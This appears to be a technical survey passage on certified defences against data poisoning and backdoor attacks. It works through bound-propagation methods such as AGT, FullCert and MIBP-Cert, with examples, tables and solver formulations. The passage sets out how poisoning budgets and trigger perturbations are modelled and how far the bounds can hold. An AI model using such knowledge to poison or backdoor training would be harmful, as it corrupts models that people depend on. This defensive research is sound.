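AGT also assumes that the attacker can tamper with n examples in each batch, regardless of what they did in earlier batches. If a dataset of a million examples is split into batches of 1,000 and n = 10, AGT allows for 10 poisoned examples in each of the 1,000 batches, or 10,000 in one pass through the data. In the next pass, the attacker can pick a different 10,000 or alter the same ones differently.

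The guarantee therefore covers a much stronger attacker than one who poisons 10 examples in the whole dataset. But it doesn't cover every attacker who poisons 11, because all 11 could fall into the same batch. To cover an attacker who can poison n examples in the whole dataset, the guarantee must allow n in every batch. Covering the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require n = 250. If n is as large as the batch, the replacement rule returns [−κ, κ] regardless of the data.

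A budget counted per batch can look smaller than it is. In the experiments on household electricity use, the largest budget was n = 10,000, which was also the batch size, so it allowed for small changes to all of the roughly two million training examples. The bounds on the model's error were still not vacuous.

Larger batches reduce the effect of each poisoned example. If the batch of four is repeated 100 times to make a batch of 400, one replacement with κ = 2 gives [−0.032, 0.182], hardly wider than the clean interval. Sosnin and colleagues also got tighter bounds from larger batches in the electricity experiments when they held n at 100. They trained their digit classifier for three passes with all 60,000 MNIST images in every batch, so the budget per batch is the same as the budget for the dataset. In the calculation, however, the attacker can still choose new examples in each pass.

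The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 has neither kind of slack. It gives each training example a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker has tampered with it, and limits the sum of these variables to n over the whole dataset. Every update and every parameter uses the same variables, so the solver cannot change which examples are tampered with partway through training. The whole training run must therefore be solved as one large problem, so the method works only for very small models.

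For larger models, Sosnin and colleagues suggest assuming a weaker attacker instead, one who does not know the order of the data and whose poisoned examples are spread evenly at random over the batches. A batch is then unlikely to contain many poisoned examples. Suppose 1,000 of the million examples are poisoned. The worst-case calculation has to treat an entire batch as poisoned. After a random shuffle, however, a batch contains one poisoned example on average, and the chance that any of the 1,000 batches contains more than eight is about 0.1%, so the developer can compute the bounds with n = 8.

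The guarantee is probabilistic and fails if the shuffle puts too many poisoned examples in the same batch. Reshuffling before each pass adds to the risk, so ten passes would raise it to about 1%. The guarantee also requires the developer to keep the order secret, or to draw it only after collecting the data. An attacker who knew the order in advance could alter 1,000 examples that all belong to the same batch.

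## From parameter bounds to a guarantee about a prediction

When training ends, the software has a box that contains every set of parameters that an allowed attack could have produced. To certify a prediction, it runs one more forward pass on the test input, with intervals for the weights. This gives an interval for each class's score, the number the network outputs for that class. If the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, every model in the box predicts that class, so no allowed attack can change the prediction.

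Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and birds, and for one picture the intervals are [2.1, 3.0] for cat, [0.4, 1.7] for dog and [−1.0, 0.9] for bird. The certificate holds because 2.1 is greater than 1.7. If the interval for dog extended to 2.4, the certificate would fail, but the bounds would still rule out bird.

Comparing separate intervals can miss a guarantee, because the scores depend on the same hidden neurons. If the dog score lies in [0, 2] and the cat score always equals the dog score plus 1, the cat score lies in [1, 3]. The intervals overlap even though the cat score is always higher. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly avoids this problem. The framework that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2025 allows this, since the objective J can be any weighted sum of the scores.

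The two-input network from the worked example predicts class 1 if its single output is positive and class −1 if it is negative, so a certificate requires the whole output interval to lie on one side of 0. The table shows how this test can turn out, using the weight box after the single update. The last column gives the true upper limit, which the outputs of reachable models approach but never exceed.

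| Test input | Output over the box | True upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1) | −2 to −0.10 | −0.27 |
| (1, 1) | −2 to −0.48 | −0.56 |
| (1.6, 1) | −2 to 0.10 | −0.13 |

The test certifies class −1 for the first two inputs and fails for the third.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if every model in the box makes the same prediction as the model trained on the data as given, and "certified correct" if that prediction also matches the true label. Certified accuracy counts only certified-correct predictions, so it requires labelled test data. A deployed model receives unlabelled inputs, so a developer can prove at most that its predictions are stable.

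A stable prediction can be wrong. The input (1, 1) in the table is the network's training example and has label 1, but the network predicts −1 because one small update was not enough to learn the label. No attack within the limits would have changed this prediction, so the certificate for class −1 is valid.

Lorenz and colleagues found many stable but wrong predictions when they applied MIBP-Cert to a health survey of adults over 50. Some people had declined to answer questions about their mental health, so the calculation allowed each missing answer to take any valid value. It certified 98.6% of the predictions as stable, but certified accuracy was only 56.3%. These percentages fit a test set of 71 people with 70 stable predictions, 40 of them correct. The other 30 stable predictions were wrong, and the missing answers provably did not cause those errors. Lorenz and colleagues describe the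 56.3% as a share of the certified predictions, but the numbers fit a share of all predictions. When they took the survey data as accurate, the model was also right for 56.3% of people, so allowing for the missing answers did not lower certified accuracy.

### Predictions that fail the test although no attack can change them

For the input (1.6, 1), every reachable model predicts −1, yet the test fails. The upper bound of 0.10 combines the output weights w₅ = −0.6 and w₆ = 1.2. The attacker can't produce both at once, because the first requires moving the training example to (2, 2) and the second requires moving it to (2, 0).

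Sosnin and colleagues measured this effect on a problem small enough to try every attack. They trained a classifier with 10 parameters on 128 points of the half-circle data and retrained it for every possible flip of a single label. An optimisation solver gave exact bounds, meaning that for each parameter some flip reached the lower bound and another reached the upper bound. Even so, inputs in a narrow strip near the decision boundary could not be certified, although no flip changed their class. This looseness came entirely from treating the parameters as independent.

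On larger problems, researchers can test only some of the possible attacks. In their 2024 experiments, Sosnin and colleagues poisoned the household electricity data with changes that pushed chosen parameters in chosen directions. The parameters stayed close to their clean path, well inside the box. Randomly mislabelling retinal scans did much more harm, cutting the model's accuracy significantly but never below the certified bound. A cleverer attacker might get closer to the bounds than these simple attacks did.

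### Objectives for three kinds of attack

Certifying one prediction is a special case of bounding the attacker's objective J over the box. For three kinds of attack, Sosnin and colleagues write J as an average over k inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. In their formulas, 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and class(x, θ) is the class that the model with parameters θ predicts for x.

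An untargeted attack tries to make the model useless, so J is the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/k) Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

For squared error, the worst loss on an input occurs at the end of the output interval farther from the label. For cross-entropy, it occurs when the true class has its lowest possible probability.

A targeted attack tries to push particular predictions outside a safe set S:

J(θ) = (1/k) Σ 1[class(xᵢ, θ) ∉ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

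The safe set may contain only the true label, in which case certified accuracy is 1 minus the upper bound on J. It can also contain harmless errors. Sosnin and colleagues give the example of a driving system, where mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe but the reverse is not. To check an input, the software discards each class whose highest score is below the lowest score of some other class. If all the remaining classes are in the safe set, the attack cannot succeed on that input, even if it can change the prediction.

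A backdoor attack also changes the test input, so the formula includes V(x), the set of inputs that the attacker can make out of x by adding a trigger:

J(θ) = (1/k) Σ 1[some x* in V(xᵢ) has class(x*, θ) ∉ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

For all three objectives, the software finds the worst case for each input separately and averages the results. This is sound because the highest value of an average is never greater than the average of the highest values. It is pessimistic because the attacker may need a different poisoned dataset for each input. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives an example with two test inputs, where the attacker has enough poisoned examples to flip either prediction but not both. Certifying the two inputs together proves that at least 50% of the predictions stay correct, while certifying them separately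 proves nothing about accuracy.

Certifying inputs one at a time lost much less accuracy in Wang and colleagues' measurements of their own defence, which combines the votes of many models. When an attacker could insert or remove one training example, joint certification proved at most 0.96 percentage points more accuracy. They did not measure the difference for attackers who could insert or remove more. AGT could also certify inputs jointly, but Sosnin and colleagues certify them one at a time because joint certification takes more computation.

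### Why a backdoor certificate must let the input vary

A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, so a certificate for the clean input alone does not rule out a backdoor. For example, suppose the test input (1.4, 1) to the two-input network has the label −1. The table shows that its prediction is certified correct against an attacker who alters the training example. Now suppose the attacker can also shift each coordinate of the test input by up to 0.2, which allows (1.6, 0.8).

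| Training example | Output for (1.4, 1) | Output for (1.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Left at (1, 1) | −1.33 | −0.93 |
| Moved to (2, 1.9) | −0.30 | 0.11 |

Neither the shift nor the poisoning alone changes the prediction, but together they change it from −1 to 1. To cover this attack, the software must start the final forward pass with the intervals [1.2, 1.6] for the first input and [0.8, 1.2] for the second, along with the weight intervals. The output interval is then [−2.8, 0.58], which includes 0, so the software correctly withholds the certificate.

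Letting the input vary also exposes weaknesses unrelated to poisoning. On the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues allowed the same maximum change to each pixel in training and at test time. Even with no poisoned training data, a change of 0.009 at test time was enough to reduce certified accuracy on inputs with a trigger to below 50%. They note that a tighter method for the final forward pass could give stronger guarantees. Such a method can use the existing box without repeating the training.

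The certificate covers only the triggers in V(x). If V(x) allows only small changes to each pixel, the certificate does not cover a bright sticker in one corner. To cover an unknown trigger phrase in text, V(x) would have to include every phrase the attacker might insert.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the attacker by four limits, on the number of altered training examples, the change to each one's input, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. They look for all combinations of limits under which the prediction stays the same, because raising one limit may require lowering another. Their definition of robustness, like certified stability, does not require the prediction to be correct.

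### How much FullCert could prove

In their main FullCert experiments, Lorenz and colleagues set the same limit ε on changes to the training data and to the test input. They trained three-layer ReLU networks on two binary classification problems, using batches of 100 for up to 100 epochs.

| | Two-Moons | MNIST, 1 against 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 9,831 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.05 |
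| Limit ε on each change | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Certified accuracy from scratch | 75% | 60% |

A model that gave every input the same answer would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answers, so 50% is the baseline for these results. The MNIST result is only 10 points above this. The permitted changes are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

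Lorenz and colleagues then tried starting from a partly trained model. They trained on 100 unaltered examples until the model reached a chosen accuracy, and ran FullCert from there. Better starting models led to higher final certified accuracy, partly because they need fewer updates and the box widens with every update. The gain from the further training shrank as the starting accuracy rose, and vanished when the model was already near its best accuracy. The highest certified accuracies therefore came mostly from the 100 examples that the attacker could not alter. The guarantee is valid only if the developer can be sure that those examples are clean.

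Further experiments on Two-Moons used two-layer networks without pretraining. Each result is the mean of ten runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| Limit ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% ± 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% ± 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% ± 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% ± 14.8 |

The last figure is below 50% because an input without a certificate counts as a failure even if the model classifies it correctly. Results varied widely at the larger limits because the bounds failed to settle in some runs, depending on the initial parameters.

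Lorenz and colleagues also varied the training settings with ε at 0.01. Learning rates from 0.01 to 10 gave certified accuracies between 71% and 75%, with the best result at 1. They suggest that a higher rate helps because the model needs fewer updates. Batches of 50 to 1,000 examples gave between 70.5% and 72.5%. Larger batches help AGT when the attacker can poison only a limited number of examples, but they don't help FullCert, which lets the attacker alter every example. Certified accuracy was 71.5% with 10 neurons per hidden layer, 79% with 30 and 63% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that larger networks do better until the looseness of the bounds outweighs the benefit. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because these figures appear to come from single runs and the standard deviation between seeds at this ε was 11 points.

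### One input or all inputs

A certificate applies to one test input or, if it covers test-time changes, to a small region around that input. Certified accuracy measures how often certificates succeed on a test set, and it predicts how often they will succeed on new inputs only if those resemble the test set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) contrasts certificates for individual inputs with earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), which guarantees overall accuracy but assumes that training and test data come from similar distributions. Certificates for individual inputs don't need that assumption.

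No method can certify every input as stable unless the attacker cannot move the decision boundary. If poisoning moves the boundary even slightly, the inputs between its old and new positions change class. A method can at most find the region where the boundary might lie. Inputs in Two-Moons have only two coordinates, so Lorenz and colleagues could draw this region as a band between two curves. The boundary of every reachable model lies inside the band, so every point outside the band is certified.

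Nobody can draw such a map for images with hundreds of pixels, but a developer can run the test on each input as it arrives. MIBP-Cert does this and returns a class if the bounds prove that every model in the box would predict it. Otherwise it gives no answer.

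## Why the bounds widen as training goes on

The box that interval methods compute starts as a single point and gets wider with every update. On a long enough run it becomes too wide to be useful, even when the attacker can barely move the true parameters. Part of the widening comes from the subtraction rule and part from using boxes, so tightening the arithmetic inside each update does not remove all of it.

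### The growth formula

Let r(t) be the radius of a parameter's interval after t updates, meaning half its width, and let g(t) be the radius of the interval for its average gradient. The new upper bound is θ_U − αΔ_L and the new lower bound is θ_L − αΔ_U. Subtracting one from the other and halving gives

r(t+1) = r(t) + α·g(t).

Neither α nor g(t) can be negative, so the radius never shrinks. This holds even for clean batches and even if every possible run is converging to the same point.

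The gradient's radius has two sources. Poisoned examples in the current batch contribute an amount ρ, which would be there even if the parameters were known exactly. The width of the box contributes the rest, because uncertain parameters give uncertain gradients. Take r(t) to be the largest radius of any parameter, and suppose that g(t) is at most L·r(t) + ρ, where L measures how strongly a wider box widens the gradient intervals. Then

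r(t+1) ≤ (1 + αL)·r(t) + αρ.

Starting from r(0) = 0, the radius is at most αρ after one update and αρ(1 + (1 + αL)) after two. Each further update adds a term that is 1 + αL times the previous one, and the sum of this geometric series is

r(T) ≤ (ρ/L)·((1 + αL)^T − 1).

The attacker's power appears only in ρ, which multiplies the whole expression, while the number of updates is in the exponent. For example, under replacement with clipping threshold κ, ρ is at most 2nκ/b for n poisoned examples in a batch of b. Doubling the batch size halves this limit, and with it the bound on the box's width. But if the box grows by 10% at every update, seven more updates roughly double its width again.

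When αL is small, (1 + αL)^T is close to e^(αLT), so the growth depends mainly on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates, and halving one while doubling the other changes it little.

In a neural network, L also increases as the box widens. Gradients contain products of weights, and the radius of a product includes the product of the two radii. This term is negligible for narrow intervals and dominant for wide ones. As the box widens, more neurons also have an input interval that contains 0, and the ReLU slope for each of these becomes [0, 1]. The formula with a constant L therefore describes early training, and the bounds can grow faster later.

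Clipping eventually stops the exponential growth. Every clipped gradient lies between −κ and κ, so g(t) is at most κ and r(T) is at most ακT. With α = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and 100 updates, no radius can exceed 5. But a box that has reached this limit gives the developer no protection, because 100 clipped updates cannot move a parameter by more than 5 on any dataset.

### One parameter and 100 updates

A one-parameter example shows how large the error can get. Let the loss be (λ/2)(θ − x)², whose minimum is at θ = x, and suppose that the attacker can place x anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. The gradient is λ(θ − x). With αλ = 0.1, the update is

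θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − x).

Interval subtraction adds a tenth of the gradient term's radius to the radius of θ, so r becomes r + 0.1(r + 0.01) = 1.1r + 0.001. After T updates the radius is 0.01 × (1.1^T − 1).

As with the earlier model θx, simplifying the update so that θ appears only once removes the slack:

θ ← 0.9θ + 0.1x.

The interval rules then give a radius of 0.9r + 0.001 after one update, and 0.01 × (1 − 0.9^T) after T updates. This is the exact radius of the reachable set.

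| Updates | True radius | Radius from interval subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.0093 | 0.098 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 138 |

After 100 updates the interval is almost 14,000 times too wide, because interval subtraction ignores the link between θ and its gradient. A high θ has a high gradient, which moves it back down, so runs that start apart move closer together. Interval subtraction combines the highest θ with the lowest gradient, which belongs to a different θ. As a result, the interval grows by 10% at each update instead of shrinking by 10%.

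For a general loss, the equivalent simplification is to bound how the whole update changes with θ, which requires bounds on the second derivatives of the loss. A model with a million parameters has a trillion second derivatives, counting each pair of parameters twice.

### When the box reaches the optimum

In the FullCert paper, Lorenz and colleagues study when certified training converges. They simplify the problem by assuming a convex loss and using the whole dataset in each batch, because no general proof of convergence exists for neural networks.

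They first imagine an exact certifier that adds no slack. Its set of models converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every allowed dataset, so if the set does not converge, some allowed attack could have stopped the model from converging. If the exact set converges but a real certifier's bounds do not, the over-approximation must be the cause.

To study that, they adapt a proof that Léon Bottou published in 1998. It assumes that the gradient is zero only at a single optimum θ*, that gradients are bounded, and that the learning rate decreases without reaching zero. Bottou tracks h(t) = (θ(t) − θ*)², the squared distance to the optimum. Substituting the gradient update and expanding the square gives

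h(t+1) − h(t) = −2α(θ(t) − θ*)∇J(θ(t)) + α²(∇J(θ(t)))²,

where J is the loss. The assumptions keep the last term under control. Training makes progress if the first term is negative, which requires (θ(t) − θ*)∇J(θ(t)) to be positive. For a single parameter value it always is, because the loss rises with distance from the optimum: to the right of θ* both factors are positive, and to the left both are negative.

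With intervals, the product is certain to be positive only while the whole interval for θ lies on one side of every possible optimum, since poisoning can move the optimum too. Once the interval for θ overlaps the interval of possible optima, the intervals for both factors include positive and negative values. If both are [−0.1, 0.2], interval multiplication gives [−0.02, 0.04], so progress is no longer guaranteed. The negative values come from multiplying the distance at one point by the gradient at another.

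The one-parameter example reaches this stage quickly. Suppose that training starts at θ = 1.

| Updates | True range of θ | Interval for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.342 to 0.355 | 0.333 to 0.365 |
| 23 | 0.079 to 0.098 | 0.009 to 0.168 |
| 40 | 0.005 to 0.025 | −0.43 to 0.46 |
| 60 | −0.008 to 0.012 | −3.0 to 3.0 |

The upper bound falls for the first 23 updates and then rises. At update 23 the lower bound drops below 0.01 for the first time, so the interval overlaps the possible optima. From then on, the lowest possible gradient is negative, and subtracting it pushes the upper bound away from the optimum. The smallest upper bound that interval subtraction can prove is 0.168, although every reachable model ends up within about 0.01 of 0.

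Lorenz and colleagues write that training "starts diverging" when the box contains the optimum. Their argument proves only the weaker claim that the guarantee of progress fails at this point. In the example, the interval does diverge, but its width has been growing at the same rate since the beginning. From update 23, the box's movement towards the optimum no longer makes up for this widening.

### Fewer steps or smaller steps

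Lorenz and colleagues draw two pieces of advice from this analysis. The first is to train for as few steps as possible. Fewer steps accumulate less over-approximation and give the attacker less influence over the model, so the true reachable set is smaller too. The one-parameter example supports this and helps explain why FullCert certified more when it started from a partly trained model. Starting at θ = 1, the run takes 44 updates to bring the centre of the interval within 0.01 of the optimum, and the interval radius is then 0.65. Starting at 0.1, it takes 22 updates and the radius is 0.07.

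The second piece of advice is to use a small step size, so that the parameters approach the optimum slowly and the box does not include it too early. This is hard to reconcile with the first, because smaller steps mean that more are needed to reach the optimum. For the same one-parameter loss, the next table compares runs that each cover at least 99% of the distance to the optimum.

| αλ | Updates needed | Radius from interval subtraction |
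|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The true radius is about 0.01 in every row. Larger steps give tighter bounds, and at αλ = 1 a single update reaches the optimum with no slack. Smaller steps loosen the bounds, but the bounded radius never exceeds 0.99.

The FullCert experiments with different learning rates weakly support the same conclusion. For a fixed number of updates, a lower rate always gives a narrower box, so the advice to keep steps small still makes sense, but the model will have learned less.

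The learning rate must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, because steps that are too long in that direction overshoot and make training diverge. Because of this limit on the learning rate, directions in which the loss is nearly flat need many updates.

### Exact steps, and a box that still grows

Suppose software computed every update exactly, then enclosed the result in a new box before the next update. This would solve the problem with one parameter, because the exact set is itself an interval, but it can fail with three.

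Take a quadratic loss with its minimum at 0 and this curvature matrix, which holds the second derivatives:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| θ₂ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| θ₃ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The gradient for θ₁ is θ₁ + 0.9θ₂ + 0.9θ₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. A linear model trained with squared error has a curvature matrix like this when its inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph are. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update for the first parameter is

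θ₁ ← 0.9θ₁ − 0.09θ₂ − 0.09θ₃.

The update multiplies the component of θ along the direction (1, 1, 1) by 0.72 and the components at right angles to it by 0.99. Each update therefore brings every point at least 1% closer to the minimum.

Now suppose that earlier poisoning could have left each parameter anywhere between −1 and 1, and that all the remaining data are clean. After one update, θ₁ can be at most 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.08, which it reaches from the corner (1, −1, −1). That corner moves to (1.08, −0.9, −0.9), and its distance from the minimum falls from 1.73 to 1.67. By symmetry, each parameter can reach 1.08 or −1.08, so the tightest box around all possible results has a radius of 1.08 in every direction.

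That box gives exact bounds for each parameter, but it also contains points that no run can reach, such as the corner (1.08, −1.08, −1.08). A run could get there only from about (0.95, −1.23, −1.23), which lies outside the original box. The next update starts from the whole new box, including this corner, and widens it by another 8%.

| Updates | True radius | Exact update, then a new box | Plain interval subtraction |
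|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 2.16 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 46.9 | 229,000 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2,200 | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ |

The true radius, which is the largest value that any single parameter can reach, rises to a maximum of 1.21 after seven updates because the set changes shape while it contracts. It then falls steadily towards 0. Exact updates reduce the growth of the box from 28% to 8% per update, but the growth is still exponential. Covering 99% of the distance along the flat directions takes 459 updates, and by then the box is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times its starting width.

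For small learning rates, the box grows whenever the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in some row of the curvature matrix add up to more than the diagonal entry. More parameters make this worse. With 1,000 parameters, a matrix that again has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and a learning rate that again shrinks the steepest direction by 28%, the box grows by almost 28% at each update even though every update is exact.

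The intervals can widen even in MIBP-Cert, which computes each update exactly with a solver and then draws a new box. Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact updates let the intervals shrink and keep training stable, because for a convex loss the term that drives progress has the right sign for every combination of a parameter value and an optimum. The intervals can shrink, as the one-parameter example shows, but this argument covers only how points move during an update, not the unreachable points that each new box adds. In the three-parameter example, the loss is convex and every point in the box moves towards the optimum, yet the box grows without limit.

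Lorenz and colleagues report that they saw no divergence or instability in practice. This is compatible with the example because their runs were short. On the half-circle data, they usually trained for 5 to 10 epochs with 100 training points and a batch size of 100, which is 5 to 10 updates. Even over 10 updates, growth of 8% per update would only slightly more than double the width of a box. Solving several updates together as one problem avoids some of the intermediate boxes but takes much more computation.

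### The wrapping effect

Researchers met this problem in reachability analysis long before anyone studied it for poisoned data. Reachability analysis studies which states a changing system, such as an aircraft in gusty wind, can get into. Sosnin and colleagues describe training as a system of this kind, with the parameters as its state. The attacker's changes to each batch correspond to the wind.

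*Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes a dilemma in computing the reachable set of a system with outside disturbances. An exact description represents the set as a solid with flat faces. Each step adds the set of possible disturbances to it, which gives it more corners, and after many steps the description can become too large to handle. Simpler shapes keep the description small, but their errors may accumulate until the result is useless. Numerical analysts call this accumulation the wrapping effect, because each step wraps the true set in a larger, simpler one.

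Rotation is the simplest example. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright square gives a new square with sides about 1.41 times as long. If we do this eight times, each time rotating the last enclosure, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Rotation doesn't change a square's size, so all of the growth comes from enclosing the result after each turn.

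The remedies from that field are hard to transfer. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) encloses the solutions of differential equations by following the boundary of the reachable set and dividing it into small boxes, which limits the wrapping because small boxes have less empty space in their corners. Longer time spans can require many more boxes. In one test problem, the method needed at most 10 starting boxes and under 0.31 seconds for spans of up to 2 time units, but 56 boxes and about 20 seconds for a span of 4. Dividing the set is practical only when there are few variables, since cutting a box in half along each of 1,000 parameters would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

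Another remedy is to tilt the box so that its sides follow the directions in which the system contracts. In the three-parameter example, a box with one side along (1, 1, 1) would shrink at every update. But a neural network's curvature changes as it trains, so the best tilt changes too. Storing the tilt for a million parameters also takes a matrix with a trillion entries.

### The household electricity experiment

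AGT's experiment on household electricity use shows the bounds widening over a whole training run. Sosnin and colleagues trained fully connected networks with squared error on a public dataset of 2,049,280 measurements with 11 features each. The standard network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and went through the data once, in batches of 10,000 with a learning rate of 0.02, for about 205 updates. Throughout training, they computed the lowest and highest mean squared test error that any model in the box could have, and plotted both next to the error of the model trained on the data as given.

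The first half of the experiment varied the attacker and kept the network fixed. The second half varied the training against a single attacker, who could change each feature of up to 100 examples per batch by up to 0.01 but could not change the labels.

| Change | Effect on the error bounds | Matching term in the growth formula |
|---|---|---|
| More poisoned examples, or larger changes to inputs or labels | Looser | Larger ρ |
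| Larger batches | Tighter | Smaller ρ, and fewer updates per pass |
| Higher learning rate | Looser after the same number of updates | Larger α |
| More neurons or more layers | Looser | Larger L |

The effects all go in the direction the formula predicts. This is weak evidence for the formula's exact form, because many other formulas would predict the same directions.

Larger batches dilute the poisoned examples and reduce the number of updates. Sosnin and colleagues tried batch sizes from 100 to 10,000. One pass through the data takes about 20,500 updates with batches of 100, compared with about 205 with batches of 10,000. An attacker with a budget of 100 can also alter every example in a batch of 100.

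In AGT's experiment, a higher learning rate α made the model train faster and the bounds loosen faster. This is consistent with FullCert's slightly better results at higher rates. AGT tracks the bounds update by update, and they grow more at each update when α is larger, while FullCert compares models at the end of training, which a higher rate can reach in fewer updates.

Width and depth loosen the parameter bounds by widening the gradient intervals. A wider layer sums more uncertain terms, and each additional layer multiplies by another uncertain matrix. Sosnin and colleagues note that interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

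The bounds were not vacuous even when the attacker could alter every example, partly because the run was short and its updates were small. The learning rates of 205 updates at 0.02 add up to only 4.1. The true total may be lower, because the two AGT papers list different settings for what appears to be the same experiment. The 2024 paper reduces the learning rate during training according to α/(1 + 0.2t), while the 2025 framework paper lists no reduction. If t counts updates, the reduced rates add up to about 0.38, roughly a tenth as much. The total learning rate multiplies L in the exponent of the growth formula, so the difference could greatly affect the width of the box.

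The other experiments in the 2025 paper used even fewer updates, which the dataset sizes, batch sizes and numbers of epochs determine.

| Task | Model | Updates | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-circle data, 128 points | Linear, with cubic features | 14 | 5 |
| Half-circle data, 3,000 points | Linear, with cubic features | 10 | 3 |
| MNIST digits | Linear, on 32 compressed features | 3 | 5 |
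| Household electricity | One or more hidden layers | 205 in the standard setting | 0.02 |

The three linear models were trained with a few very large steps, the combination that gave the tightest bounds in the one-parameter example. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. A linear classifier can learn a task on simple data in three updates, but a deep network that starts from random weights usually needs thousands, and the largest models need far more.

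## Tighter bounds from optimisation solvers and barrier functions

An optimisation solver can account for dependencies between quantities that interval arithmetic treats as independent. The software expresses training as equations and inequalities, and the solver searches for the lowest and highest values of a parameter that satisfy them all. For the two-input network, it finds the exact output range, [−4, 0], because the equations for both hidden neurons contain the same x₁ and x₂.

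### A training step as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. For training, the whole numbers are yes-or-no variables that equal 0 or 1. Sosnin and colleagues give each training example i a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker tampers with the example. Under bounded changes, the altered input x̃ᵢ must satisfy

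xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ, where all the sᵢ together add up to at most n.

If sᵢ = 0, both limits equal xᵢ and the example cannot change. For removal, the update multiplies each gradient by 1 − sᵢ and divides by the number of examples left. For replacement, the solver also chooses the new examples. The analyst has to confine them to a bounded region, such as the valid range of pixel values, to limit their effect on the update, as gradient clipping does in the interval method.

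Each ReLU neuron also needs a yes-or-no variable. In the two-input network, x₄ lies in [−2, 2] and x₆ = ReLU(x₄). Let a be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

x₆ ≥ 0, x₆ ≥ x₄, x₆ ≤ 2a, x₆ ≤ x₄ + 2(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force x₆ to equal x₄. If a = 0, the first and third force x₆ to be 0, and the second then requires x₄ ≤ 0. The backward pass uses the same a for the neuron's slope, so the solver, unlike interval bounds, cannot combine a negative input with a slope of 1.

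Multiplication is the harder part because the weights are unknown during training. The forward pass multiplies them by unknown activations, and the backward pass multiplies them by unknown gradients. These products of two unknowns, called bilinear terms, are much harder for solvers to handle than linear terms. MIBP-Cert is named after mixed-integer bilinear programming.

Squared error and hinge loss fit this format exactly, but cross-entropy does not because softmax contains exponentials. Lorenz and colleagues suggest enclosing such functions between straight lines. For example, the sigmoid lies between 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5 for x from 0 to 1. This loses a little precision, which shorter line segments can recover.

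The solver finds a parameter box by minimising and maximising each updated parameter, which means solving 2m problems for a model with m parameters. It can also maximise weighted sums of parameters. Each of these maximums gives a flat face that cuts a piece off the box, leaving a polytope, a region with flat sides.

After the single update of the two-input network, for instance, the box allows w₅ = −0.6 and w₆ = 1.2, a sum of 0.6, but the attacker cannot push the sum above 0.4. Adding the condition w₅ + w₆ ≤ 0.4 lowers the upper bound on the output for the test input (1.6, 1) from 0.10 to −0.13, which certifies class −1. The box alone could not do this. It is hard to know which sums to bound, because a large model has too many combinations to try. Sosnin and colleagues describe polytopes, but their experiments with solvers use boxes.

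### Relaxed versions of the problem

A solver usually starts with an easier problem that allows more solutions than the real one, which gives a valid but loose bound. It then splits the problem, for example by fixing one neuron on in one branch and off in the other, and bounds each branch separately. It drops a branch when the bound shows that no attack there can be worse than the worst one already found. Throughout, the solver keeps track of the worst attack it has found and a proven limit on how bad any attack can be. If the worst attack reaches the limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid bound.

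An analyst can also stop after solving an easier problem, such as one where the yes-or-no variables can take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities for x₆ then gives x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1, the same line that CROWN uses as the neuron's upper bound. If the range for x₄ were [−10, 10] instead of [−2, 2], the line would be 0.5x₄ + 5, which is much looser, so the software first runs interval arithmetic to find a tight range for x₄. Relaxing the variables sᵢ in this way lets the attacker half-poison 2n examples instead of fully poisoning n.

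Another simplification replaces each product with four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope. For a weight a in [0.8, 1] and an input b in [0, 2], the product c = ab satisfies

c ≥ 0.8b, c ≥ b + 2a − 2, c ≤ b, c ≤ 0.8b + 2a − 1.6.

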